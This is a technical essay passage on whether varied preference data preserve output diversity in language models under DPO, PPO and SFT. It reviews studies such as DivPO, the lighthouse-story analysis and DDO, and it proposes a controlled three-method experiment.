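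The two DPO stages also used different data. Instruct's pairs came from the same pool of prompts as Think's, but with the thinking mode disabled, and its set also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. A cleaner experiment would run DPO with each set of pairs on both SFT checkpoints, for four runs in total. The starting point would be responsible for the difference if the Think checkpoint lost little diversity under either set, while the preference data would be responsible if the Instruct pairs reduced diversity in both models.

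The study also doesn't show whether DPO or PPO preserves more diversity. Its reinforcement learning stage used automatic checks, not human preferences, and had no KL penalty. In the Think and Instruct lines, that stage also came after DPO, so it started from a model whose diversity two earlier stages had already reduced. The 4-point recovery in Think may reflect that starting point as much as the effect of reinforcement learning, and DPO's 4-point loss may likewise reflect the model it started from as much as the effect of DPO.

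## The hypothesis that varied preference data keep outputs varied

The starting checkpoint partly explains how much diversity DPO removes, and the preference pairs may explain more. According to the preference-data hypothesis, DPO keeps outputs varied because the pairs it trains on are varied. This combines the claim that more varied pairs lead to more varied answers to a single prompt with the claim that this effect helps DPO more than it helps PPO or SFT. If only the first claim is true, varied data would be worth having but would give no reason to choose DPO.

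It is unclear who first proposed the hypothesis. It might explain why Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than SFT models, but they attribute the gain to a higher share of valid programs. The closest published claims are about performance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an analysis of five open preference datasets, calls the quality and diversity of preference data critical for improving DPO models across many skills. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) reports that preference optimisation works best when the responses in the dataset are both good and varied. Neither claim directly supports the hypothesis, because a model can improve on benchmarks and still give nearly the same answer every time.

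### Three meanings of "varied"

Preference data can vary in their answers, their annotators' opinions, or their prompts and sources. Each kind of variety leads to a different prediction about output diversity.

| What varies | Prediction for DPO | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, within a pair or from pair to pair | Answers to one prompt stay more varied if the chosen answers include many kinds of good answer | Equal variety among the rejected answers cancels the effect |
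| Annotators' opinions | Divided labels reduce the push towards one answer | Most datasets have one label per pair |
| Prompts, or the sources of the answers | Answers to different prompts become more varied; answers to the same prompt may not | Different sources may write alike |

A clear difference between the two answers in a pair may reduce likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues found to be worst when the answers were similar. Across pairs, the effect in Pan and colleagues' formula depends on how often each kind of answer is chosen relative to how often it is rejected. If comedies make up a tenth of the chosen stories and a tenth of the rejected ones, DPO doesn't push the model to write more or fewer of them. Such a dataset can help preserve the comedies that the reference model already writes, but it can't make a model that never writes comedies start doing so.

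Disagreement among annotators affects the size of the gap that DPO tries to create. Unanimous labels set no limit on that gap, but if ten people split six to four, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability is

$$\frac{\ln(6/4)}{\beta}$$

which is about 4.1 at $\beta = 0.1$. This limits how far training pushes the pair, but the limit is loose. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the majority answer still ends up 58 times as likely as the other, in line with the amplification that Slocum and colleagues describe.

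Conventional DPO also overlooks differences among annotators because it assumes uniform preferences, as Liu and colleagues note. They describe an alternative, MinMax-DPO, that minimises the largest regret across subgroups of people. This protects a minority from a very poor result, but the best compromise may still be a single answer that every group finds tolerable.

Varied prompts have the least direct connection to output diversity. A dataset with one chosen answer to each of 100,000 different prompts is varied, but it has no two good answers to the same prompt, so the model could learn a fixed reply for each kind of request. More varied prompts might even spread DPO's narrowing effect to more kinds of output. Training on pairs about programs alone may leave the model's stories mostly unchanged, but adding pairs about stories and recipes trains the model on those too.

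### PPO learns from the same pairs

The main problem with the hypothesis is that PPO's reward model normally learns from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO. When both methods use the same dataset, its variety can explain an advantage for DPO only if DPO passes that variety on to the language model while PPO loses some of it, either in the reward model or in the training that uses the reward model.

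Models trained on the same preference pairs can behave differently depending on the training method. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models with both methods on the same pairs and found that PPO performed better on average on every dataset. On pairs from StackExchange, a question-and-answer website, PPO improved on the SFT model and DPO did not. The PPO models were also far more likely to reason step by step on maths problems when asked to. The paper did not compare diversity, but Janiak and colleagues did, also using one set of pairs for both methods, and found no consistent advantage for DPO across measures.

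PPO could lose variety because it has to find good answers by sampling. Suppose 500 of 50,000 preference pairs have a chosen story told entirely in letters, and the SFT model writes such a story once in 20,000 attempts. One pass of DPO trains on all 500. If PPO samples 50,000 stories, the form will appear only two or three times, so PPO can hardly reinforce it, even if the reward model has learned to score it highly.

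The reward model might also fail to learn the variety in annotators' preferences. It gives each answer a single score. If annotators chose one story for its humour and another for its plot, the model may learn a simpler pattern that predicts most of the choices, such as a preference for longer stories. This explanation is weaker, because DPO fits the same labels with the same kind of logistic loss and can learn the same shortcut.

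DPO may also fail to pass the variety of its preference pairs on to the model's outputs. Ren and Sutherland found that the chosen answers became less likely during DPO, so 500 pairs with stories told through letters don't guarantee more such stories. PPO's reward model may transmit variety better. After training on many kinds of good story, it might give a high score to a good story of a kind that no pair contains, and PPO could then reinforce such stories whenever the language model wrote one.

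SFT on the chosen answers is a useful control because it trains on the same good answers as DPO but not the rejected ones. If variety in the chosen answers keeps outputs varied, the SFT model's outputs should be at least as varied as the DPO model's. In theory they should often be more varied, because DPO at a small $\beta$ exaggerates any difference between chosen and rejected answers. If DPO keeps more diversity, the explanation must involve the comparisons, the rejected answers or DPO's constraint to stay close to the reference model.

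A full test would train a model with each of the three methods from the same checkpoint, once on uniform pairs and once on varied pairs of equal quality. The hypothesis predicts that varied pairs will raise diversity most for DPO. If embedding diversity instead rose from 0.20 to 0.26 for every method, varied data would be useful but wouldn't explain a difference between DPO and PPO. Methods such as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) change which answers enter the pairs, but a full test also needs the PPO and SFT models.

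### The lighthouse stories

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, a study of repetitive stories by Hamilton and Mimno (2026), provides some evidence on whether a model's outputs reflect the variety in its training data. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that writes out its reasoning. Each model answered five nearly identical requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each, for a total of 20,000 stories.

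At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, with little difference between models. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. The other words were the names Mara and Elara and six more occupations, including clockmaker and librarian. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

To find where the habit came from, Hamilton and Mimno compared the stories with published novels and with the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose data they could inspect. They used a classifier to pick out the fiction in the pretraining and post-training data. The table shows how often four of the words occur per million words.

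| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, but far rarer than in the generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno report that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of the 11 words. They also give the figures by training stage.

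| Stage | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The counts by stage add up to 3,010 instead of 3,053, a difference too small to affect the argument. The study counted only the chosen answer in each preference pair, and about 92% of the chosen stories in the DPO data contain none of the 11 words. The post-training stories as a whole also cover many subjects, including fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Varied preference data do not guarantee varied output, because if a model's stories mirrored this variety, most would have no lighthouse, Elias or clockmaker.

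The percentages may exaggerate the contrast, because the prompts differ. A request for fan fiction names its characters, so Elias is unlikely to appear in the answer, whereas "Write a story" leaves everything open. The fairest comparison would use only training stories written in response to similarly open requests, and a much larger share of those might contain these words. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, which fits this possibility, but they also saw similar repetition with more complex prompts, so the open request can't be the whole explanation.

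The evidence that the rise from 3.0% to 8.0% to 10.9% caused the habit is only correlational, because nobody removed these stories from the data and retrained the model. The study also didn't compare stories from the checkpoints before and after DPO, so it can't show when lighthouses came to dominate them. In the Olmo 3 checkpoint results, the Think model lost most of its story diversity during SFT, the stage with the lowest share of these words. If other language models wrote the preferred answers, the higher share in the later datasets may also reflect a habit those models already had.

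Leaving out the rejected answers is a serious gap because DPO responds to the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the reference model uses one of the 11 words in 3% of its stories, and 8% of chosen stories contain one. If only 4% of rejected stories do, Pan and colleagues' formula gives an optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ in which 98% of stories contain one. If 12% of rejected stories do, the optimum is below 0.1%. We therefore can't tell from the 8% alone whether DPO causes the habit or opposes it. A small imbalance in the pairs could also have a very large effect, although real training would probably stop well short of either optimum.

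Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that alignment may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and towards the safest stories that remain. They leave this for future work. If they are right, PPO could produce the same result as DPO, because a reward model can also learn to penalise unsafe material. The same words appear in models from four developers, but that is no reason to blame DPO in particular.

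### Annotators prefer typical text

Even a pair with two very different answers can teach a model to be less varied if people tend to choose the more conventional one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. To model it, they add a term to the reward:

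$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the probability under a pretrained model, is a proxy for how typical the text is. A positive $\alpha$ means people favour typical answers more than their usefulness justifies. There is also a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

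Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A one-standard-deviation increase in the typicality difference raised the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness statistically, $\alpha$ was between 0.46 and 0.49.

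Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised response may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, so part of $\alpha$ may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. In a second test, five base models assigned higher probability to the preferred response in 52% to 62% of pairs across four datasets, but this test didn't match the responses for quality at all. GPT-4, rather than people, had labelled one of the datasets.

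The effect on diversity follows from the optimum that PPO and DPO share. Substituting the biased reward into $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than one, which shifts probability toward answers that were already more likely under the reference model, even among equally useful answers. If the reference model gives two equally useful answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, an unbiased reward preserves that split. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7 and the split becomes 94% to 6%.

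This calculation probably exaggerates the effect for long answers. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of equal length $T$, the formula should therefore use $\alpha/T$ in place of $\alpha$. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is then about 1.57 for ten-token answers, which turns the 60/40 split into 65/35. For 200-token answers, $\gamma$ is about 1.03 and the split barely changes. The evidence that people favour typical text is fairly good, but how much this reduces diversity is much less certain, especially for stories.

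The remedy named in the paper's title asks the model for several answers together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request, which shows that an ordinary request leaves much of a model's variety unused. The result doesn't show that annotators' preferences caused the problem, because the method changes only the prompt and would help whatever the cause.

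Typicality bias applies equally to DPO and PPO, because the derivation uses the optimum they share and both methods learn from the biased choices. It is also a reason to doubt that adding varied answers preserves diversity. If annotators usually reject the stranger story in each pair, adding pairs with more contrast gives the model more examples of strange stories being rejected. Collecting more labels would not correct this, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that such effects persist as preference datasets grow.

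### Candidate answers that vary less than people's preferences

Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether those answers cover what people want. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel advice. The responses expressed different values, for example religious or secular ones. The researchers then scored 21 language models' responses to the same prompts on the same value scales.

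People's preferences varied widely within every country, but nearly all the models' English responses leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered. On average, four responses sampled from one model included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one that emphasised economic and physical security only 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not consistently help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

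A dataset can record annotators' disagreements only to the extent that the candidate answers differ. If all four candidates offer a grieving person secular advice, an annotator who wants a religious answer can't express that preference. The annotators may still choose different candidates, but their disagreement will be about tone or length, so their different views on religious advice won't affect training.

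Zhang, Milli and colleagues next tested how the choice of candidate responses affected training. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, with three sets of candidate responses. One came from repeatedly sampling a single Llama model, and another from 21 different models. For the third, they asked one Llama model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. A GPT-4o judge chose the response in each pair that best matched a given value, such as tradition. They used these choices to train models with SFT (on the chosen responses), DPO and GRPO, and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's.

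With either of the first two datasets, all three training methods had win rates close to the 50% expected by chance. With the deliberately varied responses, win rates rose to around 70–90%. Responses from one model asked for different answers were more useful than responses sampled independently from 21 models, so the number of sources is a poor guide to a dataset's variety.

SFT on the chosen responses also improved, so the benefit did not depend on DPO's use of pairs. GRPO improved too, but the judge provided its rewards directly, so this doesn't show whether a reward model would have preserved the variety. The experiment also measured whether training could move a model towards one chosen value, not how varied its outputs were. A model that always gives traditional advice would score very well even if it were highly repetitive.

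The researchers used the same sampling technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. At least ten people labelled the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. Researchers can therefore test the effect of annotator disagreement separately from the effect of varied responses. They could keep the prompts and responses fixed, train models with DPO and PPO once on a single randomly chosen label per comparison and again on all the labels, and measure whether disagreement preserves more output diversity under DPO than under PPO.

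## Experiments that change the preference pairs and keep the method

Released models differ in their data, settings and training methods, so comparing them can't show that the preference pairs made one more varied than another. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), for example, follows the fiction of one model family from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It can show at which stage the stories become more alike, but both the data and the loss change between stages. The evidence is stronger when researchers train one checkpoint twice with the DPO loss and change only the pairs, because any large difference in output diversity must then come from the pairs. Several experiments come close to this design, though most test something narrower than the preference-data hypothesis.

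### Varied pairs and pairs that reward variety

A dataset can contain many kinds of answer without favouring any of them, or it can favour the unusual ones. Suppose a reference model writes 90% of its stories as ordinary narration and 10% as letters. In one dataset, letters make up half of the chosen stories and half of the rejected ones. In another, they make up 60% of the chosen stories and 40% of the rejected ones. The datasets are equally varied because each contains both forms equally often, but only the second favours letters.

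Under Pan and colleagues' formula, the first dataset leaves the model writing 10% of its stories as letters and 90% in the other form. At $\beta = 0.1$, the second dataset multiplies the odds of a story in letters by $(1.5/0.667)^{10}$, or about 3,300, so the optimal model writes 99.7% of its stories as letters and is less varied than the reference model. During training towards this optimum, the model passes through an even mixture of the two forms, where it is most varied. When rewarding rare answers, one therefore has to stop training early or keep measuring which answers are still rare.

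### Choosing rare answers and rejecting common ones

The best-known method of this kind is DivPO, which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. It keeps the DPO loss, with $\beta = 0.1$, and changes how the pairs are made:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores every answer.
3. Answers near the top of the pool's reward range become candidates for the chosen answer, and those near the bottom become candidates for the rejected one. A threshold $\rho$ sets how much of the range each group covers.
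4. The rarest answer in the top group becomes the chosen one, and the most common answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, by unusual words or by a language-model judge. A hypothetical pool of five stories shows how these preference pairs differ from ordinary ones.

| Story | Reward | Log-probability |
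|---|---|---|
| Polished lighthouse story | 10 | −80 |
| Polished detective story | 9 | −85 |
| Good story told in letters | 7.5 | −120 |
| Dull lighthouse story | 2.5 | −78 |
| Garbled text | 0 | −140 |

A common way to build DPO pairs is to match the best answer with the worst, here the polished lighthouse story with the garbled text. With $\rho = 0.3$, DivPO puts the first three stories in its top group and the last two in its bottom group. It then chooses the story told in letters from the top group and rejects the dull lighthouse story from the bottom group.

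The rejected answers may matter as much as the chosen ones. Because of the squeezing effect, lowering the probability of the garbled text, which the model hardly ever writes, is likely to narrow its output more than lowering that of the common lighthouse story. DivPO might therefore preserve some variety even if its chosen answers were ordinary. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the pool size, the threshold and the measure of rarity, but always selected both answers by rarity, so their results can't separate the effect of the chosen answers from that of the rejected ones.

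In the first test, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had to generate a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. All valid answers earned the same reward, so DivPO's preference pairs ranked rare valid personas above common ones. Some extra pairs ranked valid answers above invalid ones to protect quality. The SFT baseline trained on valid answers, and the DPO baseline trained on pairs that ranked valid answers above invalid ones. In the online versions, the current model generated the training answers at every step.

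In the table, the distinct share is the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. The fourth column multiplies that share by the number of valid answers in 10,000 attempts. DivPO here measures rarity by word frequency.

| Model | Distinct share | Valid answers | Distinct values in 10,000 attempts | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
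| Starting model | 24.1% | 45.5% | 1,100 | – |
| SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% | 1,700 | 500 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 2,000 | 50 |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% | 4,400 | 100 |
| Online SFT | 17.1% | 99.5% | 1,700 | 400 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 850 | 400 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 5,400 | 350 |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% for online DivPO over online DPO is in percentage points. In relative terms, DivPO produced more than six times as many distinct values. Its quality score was also slightly higher (0.141 against 0.139). Because the two runs had similar lengths and the same starting model, this is strong evidence that the choice of pairs can control output diversity under DPO.

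Among the baselines, offline DPO ended with more variety than SFT, but it had trained for a tenth as many steps. When both methods ran online, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, DPO ended with half of SFT's variety. Online DPO trains on the model's own answers, so its training data becomes less varied as the model does, which may speed up the collapse.

The second headline figure, a 74.6% gain in story diversity, comes from a task in which models list five keywords for a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 lists for each of 5,000 training titles, trained each model for 1,000 steps and sampled 16 lists for each test title. In a further test, they had the untrained Llama model turn each list into a one-paragraph story. Rarity here means low probability, and the win rate is the share of lists that the reward model ArmoRM scored above the starting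 model's.

| Model | Distinct words in 16 lists | Win rate of lists | Distinct words in 16 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | – | 766 |
| SFT | 22.8 | 82.9% | 704 |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% | 708 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 34.3 | 84.1% | 737 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.2$ | 44.4 | 75.9% | 784 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.3$ | 54.3 | 67.7% | 814 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 0.5$ | 72.1 | 39.7% | 921 |

The 74.6% gain over DPO occurs at $\rho = 0.3$, where the win rate is 16 points lower. At $\rho = 0.1$, which gives nearly the same win rate as DPO, the gain is only 10%. The gains are smaller in the full stories, at 15% for $\rho = 0.3$ and 4% for $\rho = 0.1$. DPO's lists were more varied than SFT's at almost equal quality, but SFT used ten times DPO's learning rate, which could explain the difference.

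DivPO did better on general instructions, where it kept far more variety than DPO with no visible loss of quality. After training on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, the model with $\rho = 0.4$ used 46% more distinct words than the DPO model across 32 answers to each prompt, though its answers were only 12% longer. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 42.3%, compared with 41.3% for DPO, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The diversity measures covered only wording and token probabilities, so the answers may not have contained more ideas.

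### Weighting pairs and controlling length

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) added a deviation term to the DPO objective that gives a preference pair more weight when its chosen answer differs more from other answers to the same prompt.

The effect of such weights depends on whether labels disagree. If a share $p$ of labels prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the two answers have deviations $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, the weighted loss is lowest when the implied odds of preferring $a$ are

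$$\frac{p\,\delta_a}{(1-p)\,\delta_b}$$

Suppose 60% of labels favour a common story with a deviation of 0.2 over a rare one with a deviation of 0.4. Without weights, the model would write the common story 58 times as often as the rare one at $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier six-to-four example. With weights, the odds become 4 to 3 for the rare story, and the model writes it 18 times as often as the common one, so the mixture is still uneven.

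If every label on a pair agrees, the weight doesn't change the optimum and affects only how strongly the pair influences each training step. Since most preference datasets have one label per pair, weighting probably works mainly by making the model learn from unusual answers sooner. Deshpande and colleagues count Chung and colleagues' method among those that have increased diversity, but criticise both it and DivPO for not explicitly controlling length.

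Deshpande and colleagues' own method, Diverse-NS, builds length-matched pairs from a model's own stories. Llama 3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B each wrote 200,000 five-sentence stories containing three given words, then redrafted every story under instructions to make it less repetitive. Each pair had the redraft as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The researchers kept a pair only if the redraft was more varied than the original, scored higher for quality, reached at least the median quality of the originals and differed in length by no more than five words. From these, they selected the 3,000 pairs with the largest gains in entropy and used them to train the same model with DPO.

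The persona task was the clearest test of output diversity, because the model had been trained only on stories. The table shows the share of distinct values among 100 personas generated by Llama. The DivPO model was also trained on 3,000 pairs of stories here, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues trained theirs on the persona task itself.

| Attribute | Starting model | DivPO | Diverse-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
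| First name | 65% | 61% | 69% |
| City | 33% | 31% | 42% |
| Occupation | 41% | 39% | 49% |

Diverse-NS improved all three attributes, which suggests that a preference for unusual stories can carry over to other tasks. But differences of a few points are uncertain with a sample of 100, and the results varied by model. In Olmo-2-7B, the share of distinct occupations rose from 52% to 61%, while the share of distinct cities fell from 31% to 27%.

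Quality results were also mixed. Olmo-2-7B's average score for stories rose from 0.1435 to 0.1464, but Llama's fell from 0.1451 to 0.1405. The paper's text describes Llama's quality as having improved, which contradicts its table. There was no human evaluation. The trained models also wrote longer stories than before, even though lengths were matched within each preference pair.

A version of the method that takes less compute replaced both filters with simple word statistics. These correlated only weakly with the original measures (0.20 for diversity and 0.24 for quality), yet this version performed about as well. The redrafting instructions and the length limit may therefore matter more than the exact filters. Running DPO on ordinary story pairs would have helped to test this, but the comparison included only the starting model, DivPO and the two versions of Diverse-NS.

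Another way to supply more variety is to compare groups of answers. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) adapts DPO and IPO to contrast a set of chosen answers with a set of rejected ones. This lets the training favour a property that only a set can have, such as a range of genres. Llama 3-8B models trained this way wrote fiction with more varied words and genres than models trained on single pairs. However, the single-pair baselines used only one answer from each set, so the gain could also come from training on more answers.

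### Several successful routes from one decision

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents, which are language models that take a series of actions to complete a task. Its method, Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO), starts with a successful run, returns to a decision partway through and uses a larger model to propose other actions. The larger model continues each alternative to the end, and the environment records whether it succeeded. The result is a set of branches from the same decision, and often more than one succeeds.

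DDO also changes the loss. Ordinary DPO can train a model to prefer successful branches to failed ones, but those comparisons don't specify how to divide probability among the successful branches. DDO gives each successful branch a target proportional to its reference-model probability raised to the power $\alpha$. If the reference model splits its probability 90/10 between two successful routes, $\alpha = 1$ keeps that split, $\alpha = 0$ makes it even, and the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 75/25. Unlike DivPO, DDO stops pushing towards rare answers at a defined point.

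Because the data and the loss both changed, Ko and colleagues tested each change separately. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on BabyAI, which involves finding and moving objects, and BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. "Distinct routes" is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of valid attempts, so failed attempts lower it.

| Pairs | Loss | BabyAI: success | BabyAI: distinct routes | BabaIsAI: success | BabaIsAI: distinct routes |
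|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | DPO | 76% | 0.44 | 78% | 0.30 |
| Branches | DPO | 84% | 0.43 | 94% | 0.38 |
| Separate runs | DDO | 87% | 0.46 | 83% | 0.35 |
| Branches | DDO | 92% | 0.52 | 99% | 0.47 |

The first two rows differ only in their preference pairs. Branches made DPO more successful in both games but left distinct routes almost unchanged in BabyAI. In BabaIsAI, distinct routes rose from 0.30 to 0.38, mostly because more attempts succeeded. Dividing average distinct routes by average success shows that distinct routes per success rose only from about 0.38 to 0.40 in BabaIsAI and fell from 0.58 to 0.51 in BabyAI. Varied branches thus helped DPO find solutions without making those solutions much more varied. The new loss raised distinct routes with either set of pairs.

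In a third benchmark, WebShop, the agent has to buy products from a simulated shop. Averaged over all three benchmarks, the SFT model had 0.36 distinct routes per attempt, DPO 0.31 and DDO 0.40. Two adaptations of DivPO reached only 0.32 and 0.33. Their branches probably had fewer candidates than DivPO's usual pools of 32 or 100 answers, which would make it harder to pick a rare one.

Ko and colleagues also ran SFT on the successful branches alone, the closest available comparison of SFT and DPO on the same varied data. Across BabyAI and BabaIsAI, SFT found 0.44 distinct routes per attempt when matched to DDO on training steps and 0.47 with 7.3 times as much training, while DPO averaged about 0.41. SFT found more distinct routes even though it succeeded on only 64% and 72% of attempts, compared with DPO's 89%. This is evidence against varied data giving DPO a special advantage in diversity.

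DDO's advantage over DPO is clearer in success rate than in variety. Raising DPO's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased its distinct routes from 0.31 to 0.39, almost DDO's level, and lowered its success rate by only one point, to 67%. DDO's success rate was 76%. DDO also recovered more often than DPO (75.2% against 69.7%) when the experimenters changed one action in a successful BabyAI run, so its extra routes were useful as fallbacks.

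### Varied candidates without a reward for rarity

Annotation-efficient preference optimisation (AEPO) comes closest to testing the effect of varied data alone. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and selected two for labelling. The label depended only on which answer scored higher, so an unusual answer had no built-in advantage.

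For two answers $a$ and $b$, their selection rule reduces to maximising

$$s(a) + s(b) - \lambda\,u(a,b)$$

where $u(a,b)$ is the similarity between the two answers' embeddings, and $s$ is an answer's average similarity to the rest of the pool. The rule uses $s$ as a stand-in for quality, on the assumption that good answers tend to resemble many others. Suppose two near-copies each have $s = 0.8$ and a similarity to each other of 0.95, while a third answer has $s = 0.6$ and a similarity of 0.4 to the first. At $\lambda = 0$ the near-copies win, 1.6 to 1.4. At $\lambda = 1$ the first and third answers win, 1.0 to 0.65.

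Jinnai and Honda used a reward model instead of human annotators and trained Mistral-7B with DPO on prompts from AlpacaFarm. They then used a different reward model to compare the trained models' outputs with the SFT model's. Win rates were 55.3% at $\lambda = 0$, 60.3% at 0.5 and 1.0, and 59.8% at 2.0, compared with 57.1% for random pairs sampled in the same way. Near-copies made poor training pairs, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that similar answers cause more likelihood displacement.

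These figures measure quality. Jinnai and Honda used embeddings and distinct n-grams to confirm that their selected pairs were more varied, but they scored the trained models on rewards, win rates and question-answering benchmarks. The AEPO results therefore support using varied pairs to improve DPO but provide no evidence that such pairs preserve output diversity.

### The missing three-method experiment

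None of these experiments varies the diversity of the pairs at fixed quality and size and then trains DPO, PPO and SFT on each version. Such a test could start with one SFT checkpoint and 100 sampled answers to each of several thousand prompts. Annotators would group each prompt's answers by central idea and rate their quality. The researchers would then build two datasets from the same prompts:

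- The narrow dataset takes both answers in every pair from the prompt's most common group.
- The varied dataset draws pairs from many groups, with both answers in a pair from the same group.

Keeping each pair within one group makes every idea equally common among the chosen and rejected answers, so the varied dataset doesn't reward rarity. It also limits how much the similarity between paired answers varies, which could otherwise affect likelihood displacement. The datasets should match in number of pairs, answer length, quality of the chosen answers and quality gap within pairs. A third dataset could use the same groups but choose rare ideas over common ones, as DivPO does.

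Researchers would train models with DPO on the preference pairs, with SFT on the chosen answers, and with PPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. They would repeat each run with several random seeds and save checkpoints so that they could compare models at equal quality. They would then sample answers to new prompts, measure embedding diversity, and count the distinct good ideas.

The key quantity is how much more DPO gains from varied pairs than PPO does. If $D$ is output diversity,

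$$\Delta = \left(D_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{varied}} - D_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{narrow}}\right) - \left(D_{\text{PPO}}^{\text{varied}} - D_{\text{PPO}}^{\text{narrow}}\right)$$

Replacing PPO with SFT in the same calculation gives DPO's extra gain over SFT. $\Delta$ can be positive even if PPO's outputs remain more varied than DPO's. For example, if DPO rose from 0.15 to 0.22 and PPO from 0.20 to 0.23, $\Delta$ would be 0.04.

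| Effect of replacing narrow pairs with varied ones | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Diversity rises most under DPO | Supports the preference-data hypothesis |
| Diversity rises equally under all three methods | Varied data help but don't explain differences between methods |
| Diversity rises under DPO and SFT but not PPO | PPO loses the variety in its reward model or its sampling |
| Diversity rises most under SFT | The good examples carry the variety, and comparisons add nothing to it |
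| Diversity changes under none of them, but DPO gains from the third dataset | DPO preserves variety only when the labels reward it |

If PPO failed to benefit, the researchers could have its reward model score good answers from rare groups that were not in its training data. High scores would suggest that sampling was the cause, while low scores would suggest a problem with the reward model.
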